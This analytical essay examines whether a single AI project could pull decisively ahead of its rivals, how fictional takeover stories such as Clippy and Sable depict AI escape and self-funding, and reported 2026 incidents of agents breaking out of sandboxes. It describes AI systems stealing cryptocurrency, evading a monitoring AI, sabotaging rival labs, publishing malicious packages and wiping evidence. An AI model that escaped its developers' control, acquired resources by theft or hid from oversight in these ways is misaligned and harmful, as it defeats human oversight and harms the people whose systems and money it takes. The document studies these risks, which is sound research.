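Hanson agrees that the brains differ only modestly. He argues that the difference mattered because it let early humans innovate faster, mainly by copying one another, rather than because it made them much better at doing things. There may be a threshold at which a species copies well enough for discoveries to accumulate over generations instead of being lost when the discoverer dies. This is a distributed model, in which human power comes from large numbers of people pooling what they know.

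I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that would improve itself alone. The way humans got ahead of other species is poor support for that idea, because no single human outran the others. It better supports the idea that a whole group can leave another behind when the other can't copy it, as chimpanzees couldn't copy writing or agriculture. Rival AI companies can copy each other by reading each other's papers and hiring each other's staff.

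### Large steps or small ones

A project could also get ahead by making a major discovery before anyone else does. This is more likely if progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones.

Hanson's main argument is that innovation comes mostly in many small steps, and that AI looks like other fields in this respect. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he cites the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Its speed or efficiency doesn't rise perfectly smoothly, but even the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total improvement. Large ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

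Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that if research in one field is lumpier than in others, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. But the distribution of citations has almost the same shape in most fields once you divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine learning to fit this pattern, and invited anyone who disagreed to check the citation data.

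Hanson acknowledged a weakness in the test. Citations might depend on a paper's rank in its field rather than the size of its contribution. The top paper in a stagnant field would then get the same share of citations as the top paper in a revolutionary one, and the distributions would match even if progress were lumpier in some fields than in others. Hanson thought this unlikely. The test also can't detect discoveries that a company keeps secret, which are the kind the breakaway argument is about.

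A commenter on the post gave the atomic bomb as an example. Many of the improvements that went into it didn't increase any weapon's yield, because no working weapon existed yet. Once combined, they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. A rival that was 95% of the way there would still have had no bomb. Small, steady advances in research can therefore produce a sudden jump in the capability the research is meant to achieve.

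Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Without using any of the knowledge people had built up about the game over centuries, it became stronger than earlier programs that had learned from human games. Yudkowsky stressed how fast it improved and noted that it did so without redesigning itself. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change your view of how large earthquakes usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. A year or so later, he called AlphaGo a "lump", meaning an unusually large single advance, but one in line with seventy years of computing.

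Unlike most work, Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so a program can generate unlimited practice. The general-purpose models that followed started from vast amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that a capable system needs a lot of accumulated content. But Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. This mistake doesn't refute the claim about lumpiness, because progress can be fast without being lumpy.

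Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are the best recent candidate for a lump. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. Yudkowsky could fairly call this a large step. But four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that anyone could download. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 came 130 days after the first proprietary model to reach its score.

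### What a lead is worth

Whether 130 days is a long time depends on how fast everyone is moving. Suppose that the output of an AI project, meaning the amount of useful work it gets done in a month, doubles every T months, and that a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader's output is then larger by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Output doubles every | Value of a 6-month lead | Value of a 2-month lead |
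|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

At roughly today's pace, a company that is six months ahead has a better product. If every company's output doubled each month, the same six months would make the leader 64 times as productive as its rivals. Faster progress across the board would therefore widen the gap in output even if the lead stayed at six months.

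A leader can exceed the combined output of four equally lagging rivals only if it produces more than four times as much as each of them, which requires a lead of more than two doublings. That is more than two years if output doubles annually, but just over two months if it doubles monthly.

The argument that one project could outrun the rest of the world assumes that its gains stay inside the project. Hanson doubted this from the start. Staff change jobs, products reveal how they work, and rivals try harder to achieve something once they know it is possible. Firms also trade, and in the 2008 debate Hanson expected AI projects to share or sell much of what they developed, since a project that cuts itself off has to invent everything itself. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs built in different ways could usefully swap parts of their minds, and expected the most important improvements to stay within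 the project that made them.

Leakage limits how far ahead one project can get. If every discovery reaches rivals within two months and they can use it immediately, no project is ever more than two months ahead, and the right-hand column of the table shows the upper limit on a leader's advantage.

Leaks are usually slower and less complete than this, and the leader may be growing faster than its rival. Suppose that, without leaks, the leader doubles its output every 3 months and the rival every 6 months. In two years the leader doubles eight times and the rival four times, so the leader ends up 16 times ahead, and the gap keeps growing.

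If leaks close a tenth of the gap each month, measured in doublings, the gap eventually stops growing. Before leaks, the leader gains 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 of a doubling on the rival every month. Leaks remove the same amount once the gap reaches (1/6) ÷ 0.1, or about 1.7 doublings, so the leader stays about 3.2 times ahead. If leaks close a quarter of the gap each month, the leader stays only about 1.6 times ahead.

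So leakage eventually stops the lead from growing, but the lead can still be enormous. If the leader speeds up to one doubling a month and nothing else changes, the gap settles at more than 300 times with the slower leaks and about 10 times with the faster ones. Much leakage is limited by how fast people act, as when an engineer resigns, serves out a notice period and explains things to new colleagues. If research speeds up and this process doesn't, leakage will help rivals less, even if secrets leak as reliably as before.

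### How far ahead the leaders are

The top developers' models are close in capability in late 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Epoch's newsletter reported its score as 174, five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress at the average rate since 2024.

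This lead lasted about a week, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models together at the top of the index. OpenAI must already have had the model, or most of it, when Anthropic appeared to pull ahead, because it couldn't have done four months of research in a week. Release dates are therefore weak evidence of who is ahead at a given time.

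Which model ranks first also depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A lead in software engineering would probably help a project pull ahead more than a lead in mathematics, since AI research consists largely of writing and running code. But these gaps are small, and the scores shift by a couple of points when Epoch re-estimates them. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166.

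Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long an ability takes to become generally available. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at release. If one developer's publicly released models were pulling away from the rest, this lag should keep growing, but so far it hasn't clearly done so.

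Other measurements put the followers further behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or not, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with the gap always between four and 14 months.

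A project with a typical lead of three to seven months would have 1.2 to 1.5 times the output of the project behind it if output doubles every year, and 8 to 128 times if it doubles every month. Nobody knows which doubling time to use, because the Epoch index measures test results and there is no agreed way to convert its points into output.

The lag may be so short partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company can send a rival's model many questions, collect the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. It gets some of the benefit of the rival's research without seeing the weights or the methods. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Kimi's developer Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported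 in November that one US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can pass a leader's capabilities to rivals very quickly. The leader has some control over this, because rivals can't query a model that nobody outside the company can use. A developer that only distils will also tend to stay behind the model it copies, so it will lose ground if the leader stops releasing its best work. A company that withholds its best model loses sales to competitors that release theirs. But if AI research done by AI became more valuable than selling access, withholding the model would be the better business decision.

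Companies already have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier in private, and the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is clearest in the internal models. If the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, an open-weight model three months behind the public model is six months behind the internal one. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could also be larger or smaller than it appears, since both have internal models and neither publishes their scores.

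Anthropic said the redactions in METR's report were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So the company thinks it has secrets worth keeping. METR saw the information and described the kinds of evidence that were missing, but did not publish the evidence itself. This modestly supports the premise that gains can stay inside a project, at least for some months.

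### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A leader might be far more productive than its rivals and still be unable to defeat them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who wrote *The polarity problem*, built a formal model of this last step. Two power-seeking AIs appear one after the other. The first tries to disable the second for good, and the second tries to protect itself in time. The model has four durations:

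- **Takeoff time (TT):** how long an AI takes, once it exists, to become able to act.
- **Lag time (LT):** how much later the second AI begins.
- **Attack time (AT):** how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT):** how long it takes to plan and carry out a defence.

The first AI can attack at TT + AT. The second is safe from LT + TT + DT onwards. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the first AI wins if

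AT < LT + DT

If the second AI lags the first by 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the second AI is safe after 18 days and survives. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the second AI is lost before it can act. With moderate uncertainty about each duration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second.

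Because of this cancellation, a slow takeoff in this model does not affect whether there is a single winner unless it also shortens the lag or changes how long attacks and defences take. This is surprising, because people often assume that it would prevent one. But the result assumes that both AIs have the same takeoff time, and that an attack always succeeds against an undefended target and always fails against a defended one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff matters if attacks succeed only with some probability.

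They suspect that attackers have the advantage in cyberwarfare, at least when neither side invests much. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If both sides have the resources to find one flaw each, they will probably find different ones, so the attack works. With far more resources, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws and may gain the advantage. Cheap AI labour for finding flaws could therefore help defenders, provided they get to use it first.

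Defenders who rely on open-weight models might not keep up with a leading project, because those models lag behind the frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than Raschka finds overall. The UK government's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If lags like these carried over to much more powerful systems, these defenders would lose to any attack that took less than about half a year to prepare. The leading developers are much closer to each other, so the outcome between them would depend mostly on how long an attack takes compared with a defence.

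An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a more elaborate version of the model, each AI maximises expected utility. Suppose the first AI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack left it no worse off than leaving the rival alone, it would attack however small the chance. The consequences of failure, such as retaliation or the loss of a trading partner, deter it from attacking.

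Uncertainty about who is ahead also makes an attack less attractive. An AI that might really be second could be hit while it is preparing its own attack and has no defence, which is the worst outcome for it. Secrecy about internal models has this effect on developers now: Anthropic and OpenAI can't see each other's best systems, so neither can be sure that it leads. (How rival developers behave when they are racing is a subject in its own right.)

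Additional rivals make a single winner less likely, because the first AI has to beat all of them. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the chance of beating a single rival is at least 92%. At 92% per contest, the chance of winning five independent contests would be about 66%, and the chance of winning ten would be about 43%. But the contests wouldn't be independent if the rivals all ran on the same cloud software, or if several had distilled the same model and inherited its weaknesses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would therefore like AIs to be as varied as possible, though they note that variety could also make it harder to align them all.

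The model leaves out bargaining on the grounds that a weaker AI has no reason to make concessions to a stronger one that could take them and attack anyway. That seems right for a single encounter with no outside enforcement, but the argument is weaker for AIs that deal with each other repeatedly under governments that can punish them.

Governments are also the main reason that winning in this model is not the same as having a decisive strategic advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say the model doesn't suit a conflict between AIs and humanity, which would be more like a conventional war. An AI that disabled every rival AI would still depend on power stations, chip factories and data centres that people operate and armies can reach. Stories of AI takeover are largely attempts to explain how an AI would overcome those people and armies.

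## How stories of escaping and self-funding AI work

An AI that wanted to take over would need computers that its developer can't switch off, and money to keep them running. An AI escapes when it starts running on computers its developer does not control. It is self-funding if it earns or takes enough money to pay for its own computing power. An AI can do either without the other. For example, it could earn a fortune for its owner while still running on its developer's computers, or escape onto a stolen laptop and earn nothing.

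Writers of stories about an AI that escapes and funds itself have to decide who wants what, where the money comes from, and what everyone else does in the meantime. They tend to think least about the last question, which is where single-agent and distributed models differ most.

### The Omega Team: an AI that earns for its owners

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story, excerpted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, in which the AI does not escape. A small group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, secretly builds Prometheus, an AI that is extremely good at programming other AIs. The Omegas want to help humanity and believe that someone less idealistic will build such an AI first if they don't. Prometheus's own goals hardly affect the plot. The Omegas can't predict how those goals will change as it redesigns itself, so they keep it off the internet and strictly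 limit its output.

The Omegas first earn money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs such as transcribing audio. Each dollar they spend on cloud computing brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so their money doubles three times a day. At that rate, $1,000 grows to more than $1 million in 80 hours. Then they begin to run out of jobs, and find they can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

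The Omegas get around this limit by changing markets. Computer games look best, since they think $1 million of computing could bring back $250 million in a week. But a game has to run on the customer's machine, where Prometheus might use it to break out, so they make animated series instead. These earn $10 million a day within a month of launch and over $100 million a day after three months.

Nobody else has a comparable AI, or builds one during the years the plan takes. Amazon doesn't notice that the computing sold by one of its divisions is being used to drain money from another. Journalists suspect that the media company has a powerful AI, but a disinformation campaign mostly deters them. Investment firms see that their trading programs have stopped working, but never find out why. Eventually an alliance of companies that the Omegas control takes over the work of national governments,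 becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense with a group of people in charge.

It's now plausible that software could do small online jobs cheaply, but it's harder to believe that this would be profitable. As Yudkowsky expected Hanson to object, other AIs would bid for the same jobs and drive the pay down. So Tegmark's story works only if one project is already far ahead of all its rivals.

### Clippy: an AI that steals

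In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI works only for itself. A researcher starts an overnight training run and goes out to the bars. The system in training learns to earn high scores, called rewards, on a huge variety of tasks. During the night it works out that the reward comes from a program on a computer, and that whoever controls the computer can set the reward as high as they like.

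The AI has also read stories about a rogue AI called Clippy, and it puts the chance that it is Clippy itself at about 0.001%. An expected utility maximiser doesn't dismiss a one in 100,000 chance if the reward is more than 100,000 times as large as the alternative, and here the reward is the maximum possible, for ever. So it starts to act as Clippy would. It wants to protect the computers that hold its reward from people, though it has no grudge against them.

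Clippy steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency and spends it on rented computing at $50 million an hour. It rejects legitimate ways of earning money, such as outsourcing or share trading, as too slow. It then takes over about a billion poorly secured devices, whose owners keep paying for the electricity.

No one else in the story acts in time. The researcher is asleep, the company's alarms fail, and the training run is just small enough to avoid the rules on large ones. The government has a much bigger AI, made of many weaker models that check one another, with people checking them too. It detects a problem and warns its operators to act at once. They run it again in case of a false alarm, and Clippy disables it while they wait. Branwen therefore includes a strong defender, but it loses because its safety checks slow it down.

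That is a reasonable worry about one defender, but it's odd that there is only one Clippy. In the story, the breakthrough is partly luck, yet another laboratory has found that such jumps are possible under much broader conditions than anyone realised. If so, other runs that year should be producing similar systems. Some would probably be clumsier and get caught, and defenders would learn from them.

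### Sable: an AI that hides

Sable is the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. According to passages collected in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this amounts to at least 14,000 years of human thought. In the same passages, a new "parallel scaling law" lets Sable think better the more machines it runs on, as if 200,000 brains shared their memories.

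Sable comes out of training with goals that Galvanic didn't intend. According to the plot summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, it puts off making itself much more intelligent because it isn't sure that the result would still share its goals. In a passage that AI in Context quotes, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention.

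Sable's money comes from stolen cryptocurrency. It also gets help from people, some of whom believe it is their boyfriend. Later, people willingly give it huge amounts of computing power because it is helping them fight a pandemic they don't know it caused.

Galvanic is fairly careful. It trains Sable not to escape and has a smaller AI watch for forbidden behaviour, but neither precaution works. Other companies are also developing AI, and Sable quietly sabotages them to prevent competition. The story thus assumes that rivals would matter if Sable could not stop them first.

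### A business that owns itself

The fourth thought experiment doesn't need a clever AI. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) pointed out that a program can hold and spend Bitcoin without a bank account, so it doesn't need a person or company to own one. The program could run a network of vending machines and pay people to install and refill them.

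Legally, the program is still property and can't own anything, but a company can. Bayern, a law professor, suggested that a founder could set up a limited liability company (LLC), write into its rules that it does whatever the program decides, and then withdraw. The company could then sign contracts and own property without having a human owner.

After the founder leaves, the program keeps pursuing whatever goal the founder gave it and funds itself through sales, so nobody else needs to share that goal. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, lists possible motives for starting such a company, from charity to terrorism. For example, a donor might trust a program more than trustees to follow instructions. But LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime, because something without a body is hard to catch and impossible to punish.

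This argument depends on competition between governments, so it doesn't treat the outside world as passive. A company can do business almost anywhere while staying mostly under the company law of the place where it registered. Governments earn fees from registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s, so they compete to offer light rules and ask few questions about who is in charge. If one government banned companies run by software, founders could register under another. A world government could close this loophole far more easily, so having many actors makes control harder in this case.

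Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected that courts wouldn't let a company continue after its last member had left. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) replied that two companies could each be the other's member. Besides, only one state has to allow the arrangement, because other states would almost certainly recognise the result.

Some American states have since passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first three to 2022 in Idaho, 2023 in North Dakota and 2024 in Utah, and AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds Tennessee. These laws may not stop Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the program only controls it.

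House Bill 469, introduced in the Ohio Legislature, comes closer. It would bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers of companies and treat anything an AI earned as the property of whoever was responsible for it. But *Ohio House Bill 469*, a commentary on the bill, raises the question of what would happen to companies chartered in other states, the gap that Bayern and LoPucki both describe.

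A company like this can still go bankrupt. LoPucki expected a simple program to run a simple business for years, until circumstances changed in a way it couldn't handle. A more capable AI could adapt, but it would also have more competitors, since other people could use the same AI.

### When an AI can pay for itself

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) reduces self-funding to whether an AI can reliably earn $1 an hour if a chip costs $1 an hour to rent. If it can earn more, it can use the surplus to start copies of itself, and the copies can do the same.

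The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose one instance earns w dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run, and a new instance costs k dollars to start. If there are N instances and they spend all their profit on new ones, they can add N(w − c)/k instances a day. Their number therefore grows at a daily rate of

g = (w − c) / k

If an instance earns $30 a day, costs $20 a day to run and takes $200 to start, growth is 10/200, or 5% a day, and the number of instances doubles about every two weeks. If rivals running the same model push earnings down to $21 a day, growth falls to 1/200, or 0.5% a day, and doubling takes more than four months.

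| Earnings per day | Profit per day | Daily growth | Instances after a year, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | 5% | about 54 million |
| $24 | $4 | 2% | about 1,400 |
| $21 | $1 | 0.5% | about 6 |
| $20 | $0 | 0% | 1 |

Earnings fall by 30% between the first case and the third, but growth falls by 90% because it depends on the gap between earnings and costs. An instance that earns less than $20 can't cover its costs.

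The first row isn't a real forecast, since 54 million instances couldn't all find work at $30 a day. They would compete with each other even if nobody else had the model.

Other people would probably have the same AI, or something like it. An AI that earns more than it costs is a business opportunity for its developer and for every customer who can run it. They could also start earlier than a rogue copy, because a person could open the accounts, sign the contracts and deal with complaints. These businesses would keep adding instances as long as each one made a profit, and the added competition would lower what each instance earned. If chips were too scarce for that, the businesses would bid up chip prices, which would raise the cost of running each instance. By the time an AI could make a living without human help, it would have to compete with many legal copies of itself.

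A rogue copy would also have higher costs, because it has to hide and may have to pay middlemen. Suppose a rogue instance costs $22 a day to run and a legal one costs $20. If competition pushes earnings down to $21 a day per instance, the legal businesses still make money and grow slowly, but the rogue loses a dollar a day on every instance and can go bankrupt.

Theft avoids most of this. Rivals don't bid down the value of stolen money the way they bid down wages, and on stolen computers both c and k are close to zero. This may be why Clippy and Sable steal. But theft has victims, who try to stop it. If defenders find and shut down a fraction d of the instances each day, net growth is roughly

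g = (w − c) / k − d

If the number of running instances grows by 5% a day, defenders have to shut down more than one in 20 every day to shrink the population, whereas one in 200 is enough if growth is 0.5%. Companies that compete with a rogue AI for work slow its growth, which makes it easier to police, even if they don't know it exists.

Segerie expects the number of rogue AIs to level off, but is more worried that nobody could get rid of them. A population that has stopped growing still exists, like an endemic virus, and can spread again from a single surviving copy. The copies best at surviving would also become the most common. Segerie puts the chance of a gradual and irreversible loss of control at 60% if AIs become able to copy themselves, adapt, hide and resist shutdown. The formula doesn't address this worry because it tracks the number of instances, not how they change.

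### How much computing power rogue AIs could get

Readers of Segerie's post argued about whether such AIs would matter even if they survived. Sceptics said the AIs would live on the fringes of society and spend much of their effort avoiding detection. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers, with far fewer chips. The more work they did, the easier they would be to find, and spending large sums would attract police attention. Meanwhile, companies would be deliberately running millions of other AIs, some of them on AI research, and those would be in a much better position to do harm if they had bad goals.

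The other side replied that powerful chips are spread worldwide and that many sellers don't ask who is buying. Cutting rogue AIs off from chips completely would take an enormous international effort, and a few countries with lax rules could undo it. Even well-resourced governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and criminal hackers.

These positions are closer than they look. People who thought rogue AIs would be hard to eliminate didn't claim that rogue AIs could get even 5% of the world's chips. They expected the world to shut rogues out of most of the supply, and the rogues' position to get worse as newer chips came under tighter control. So both sides could accept a world in which a few rogue AIs of roughly human ability survive without ever catching up with the leading companies. A few people expected rogue AIs to do better, because an AI good enough at hacking might steal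 more computing power than a law-abiding company could buy. This is what happens in the Clippy story, and it requires a much more capable AI than one that only earns enough to cover its running costs.

If governments slow AI development down, rogue AIs might catch up, since they wouldn't obey the rules. Sceptics answered that a world organised enough to agree on a slowdown could also restrict the rogues' access to chips. That may be too hopeful, because rogue AIs would be harder to locate than the few large companies whose cooperation a slowdown needs.

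### Many attempts and many defenders

Takeover stories have many steps, and it's natural to object that so many things are unlikely to go right in a row. Suppose an escape takes five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the ones before it worked. The chance that all five work is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. But there may be more than one attempt. If ten AIs try and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

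1 − (1 − 0.33)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

or 98%. A story that is unlikely to come true for any particular AI can be very likely to come true for some AI.

The attempts might not be independent, though. Suppose the ten AIs are instances of one model, and the first step is to get past a security check that stops either all of them or none. All ten then have a 20% chance of failing together at that step, so the chance of at least one success can't be more than 80%, even with a million attempts. If all five steps work like this, ten attempts are no better than one, and the chance of success is 33% again.

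Copies of one model are therefore likely to succeed or fail together. If each step has the same outcome for all ten copies, there is a 33% chance that all ten escape. Ten different models from ten companies would be more likely to produce at least one escape but much less likely to produce ten.

Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the first attempt has the usual 33% chance of success, and if it fails, people improve their security enough to cut the chance of completing each step in later attempts from 80% to 50%. Each of the other nine attempts then has about a 3% chance, and the chance that any of the ten succeeds falls from 98% to about 49%. This requires someone to notice the failure and tell the other defenders. If a company hides an embarrassing incident, the chance of completing each step stays at 80% everywhere else.

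What counts as success also matters. The 98% figure is catastrophic if one success means that an AI controls the world, but if it means only that one copy is paying for its own rented server, it is a nuisance that society could survive many times. Extra AI systems add attempts at the early steps, such as escaping and finding money. They also add obstacles at the last step, overpowering everyone else, if they would resist the escaped AI rather than join it.

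### What one story can show

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the Sable story because it was plausible and easy to write, as they explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't expect events to follow the story, since every detail is one more chance to be wrong, but they do predict the outcome that the different possible routes lead to. They say ten or a hundred different stories would have been more convincing, but they didn't have room for them. They ask anyone who isn't persuaded to write an equally detailed story in which things turn out well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

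This is a fair reply to the complaint that Sable's particular plan might fail, because ten attempts are more likely to succeed than one. But it works only if the routes depend on different assumptions. If a hundred stories all assume that no other AI is strong enough to interfere, they will all fail if that assumption is false. According to the book, its case rests on the arguments in the first part, not on the details of the story. That seems right, and it means that the story can't also count as evidence for those arguments.

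Astral Codex Ten's reviewer, who also worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, objects mainly to the parallel scaling law. The reviewer takes the danger seriously but expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over several years, whereas under the scaling law one AI goes from safe to dangerous almost overnight. If Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this is likely, the reviewer says, it is their real disagreement with more moderate people and they should have argued for it; otherwise, it's unclear why they included it.

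Two other versions of the story don't depend on a breakthrough. The video channel AI in Context retold it without the scaling law, using many separate copies of Sable that reason in ordinary words, much as current models do. Its makers think that more capable versions of existing technology could be enough. But separate copies have to agree on a plan and keep to it, a problem the book's single mind doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch an alternative in which AIs spread slowly through the economy and people patch their faults as they appear, until one day the AIs could displace humanity if they coordinated. This model is distributed until the final step, when the outcome depends on whether the AIs would coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain in the sketch why they would.

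Critics would have some grounds for saying that these stories let the AI learn and plan while everyone else carries on as before. Clippy does have to defeat a government AI, and Sable has to sabotage its rivals. But no rival turns up with an equally good AI, no earlier, weaker attempt teaches defenders what to look for, and nobody who notices something wrong acts in time.

A piece of fan fiction adds one more AI to the Sable story. A rival company hears about Galvanic's run, panics, cancels three months of safety testing and runs its own AI the same weekend. This AI breaks into Galvanic's network and tries to slow Sable down. Sable notices, decides that it can't win an open race, and gives up its original plan. Competition therefore produces a second dangerous AI but also disrupts the first one's plan. Nobody else has anything to match the rival's AI, so it ends up ruling the world, though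 it keeps people alive.

The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten also doubts that an AI would need to escape. Early writers on AI risk had to explain how a machine could get onto the internet or control a factory while its makers tried to stop it. Today companies routinely connect their AIs to the internet, and the reviewer expects investors to compete to build automated factories for them. In *AI 2027*, people hand over more and more of the economy to an AI because it makes business sense. An AI in that position already has computers and money, and the people who provide them think they are getting a good deal.

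## What tests and incidents show about escape and self-funding

Since at least 2023 researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves and acquire resources such as money, and in 2026 a run of real incidents led newspapers to write that AI had "escaped". The headlines covered some very different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four kinds:

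- **Breaking in:** an AI gets into someone's computer system without permission, as a human hacker would.
- **Breaking out:** an AI gets out of the closed environment that its developer put it in.
- **Full escape:** an AI gets away from its developer altogether and keeps running elsewhere.
- **Insider infiltration:** an AI works against an organisation from a position inside it.

When Sourbut wrote in October 2026, AIs had already broken out of their environments and into other systems. For example, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical.

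An agent that has only broken out still depends on its developer, because its model runs on the developer's chips. If the developer stops the model, the agent stops too, even if it was sending commands to many other computers. To escape fully, it needs a working copy of its weights, or a substitute for them, on computers that someone else runs. The AI in the Clippy story does this in a few hours, but no real AI is known to have done it.

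### How the agents got out

Miner (2026) sorts the year's headlines about AI escapes by cause in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, a blog post for school technology staff. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a service used by their sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. At Anthropic, people had left a connection open by mistake. The company Pillar Security showed that some coding agents could stay inside the sandbox and write something that a trusted program outside would later run. The fourth headline was about a controlled experiment.

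The Anthropic case shows that an agent may need little cleverness to get into real systems. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude got into the real systems of three organisations in three incidents. According to Miner, these incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In one incident Claude published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

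In these incidents, Claude was taking a hacking test and had an open route to real targets. That doesn't fit either of the usual assumptions in escape stories very well, that the makers try hard to keep the AI in and that the AI wants to get out. The incidents do support the assumption that nobody acts in time, since Anthropic found them by searching old records.

Some critics think "rogue" is the wrong word. Fortune (2026) quotes one who says the agents in the Anthropic case did exactly what people had told them to. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport blames companies that give an agent hacking tools and let it run unsupervised for days, calling this "spectacularly negligent". The critics are largely right about the set-up, but it doesn't explain everything the agents did. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Fortune also reports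 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model made fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Unless the test rewarded stealth, wiping evidence is hard to describe as following instructions.

The role of negligence is not reassuring either, because most escape scenarios assume that someone will be careless, and events in 2026 suggest that this is one of their more plausible assumptions.

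### What agents do when they can leave

Incidents are a poor guide to how often agents would leave a sandbox if they could, because most agents never come across a way out. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested this directly at Anthropic. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Once outside, they behaved in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models had.

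Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction that large would lower a rate of one in three to a little over 1%. A company that runs millions of tasks would still see many cases at that rate, although few ordinary tasks encourage this behavior as strongly as the test tasks did.

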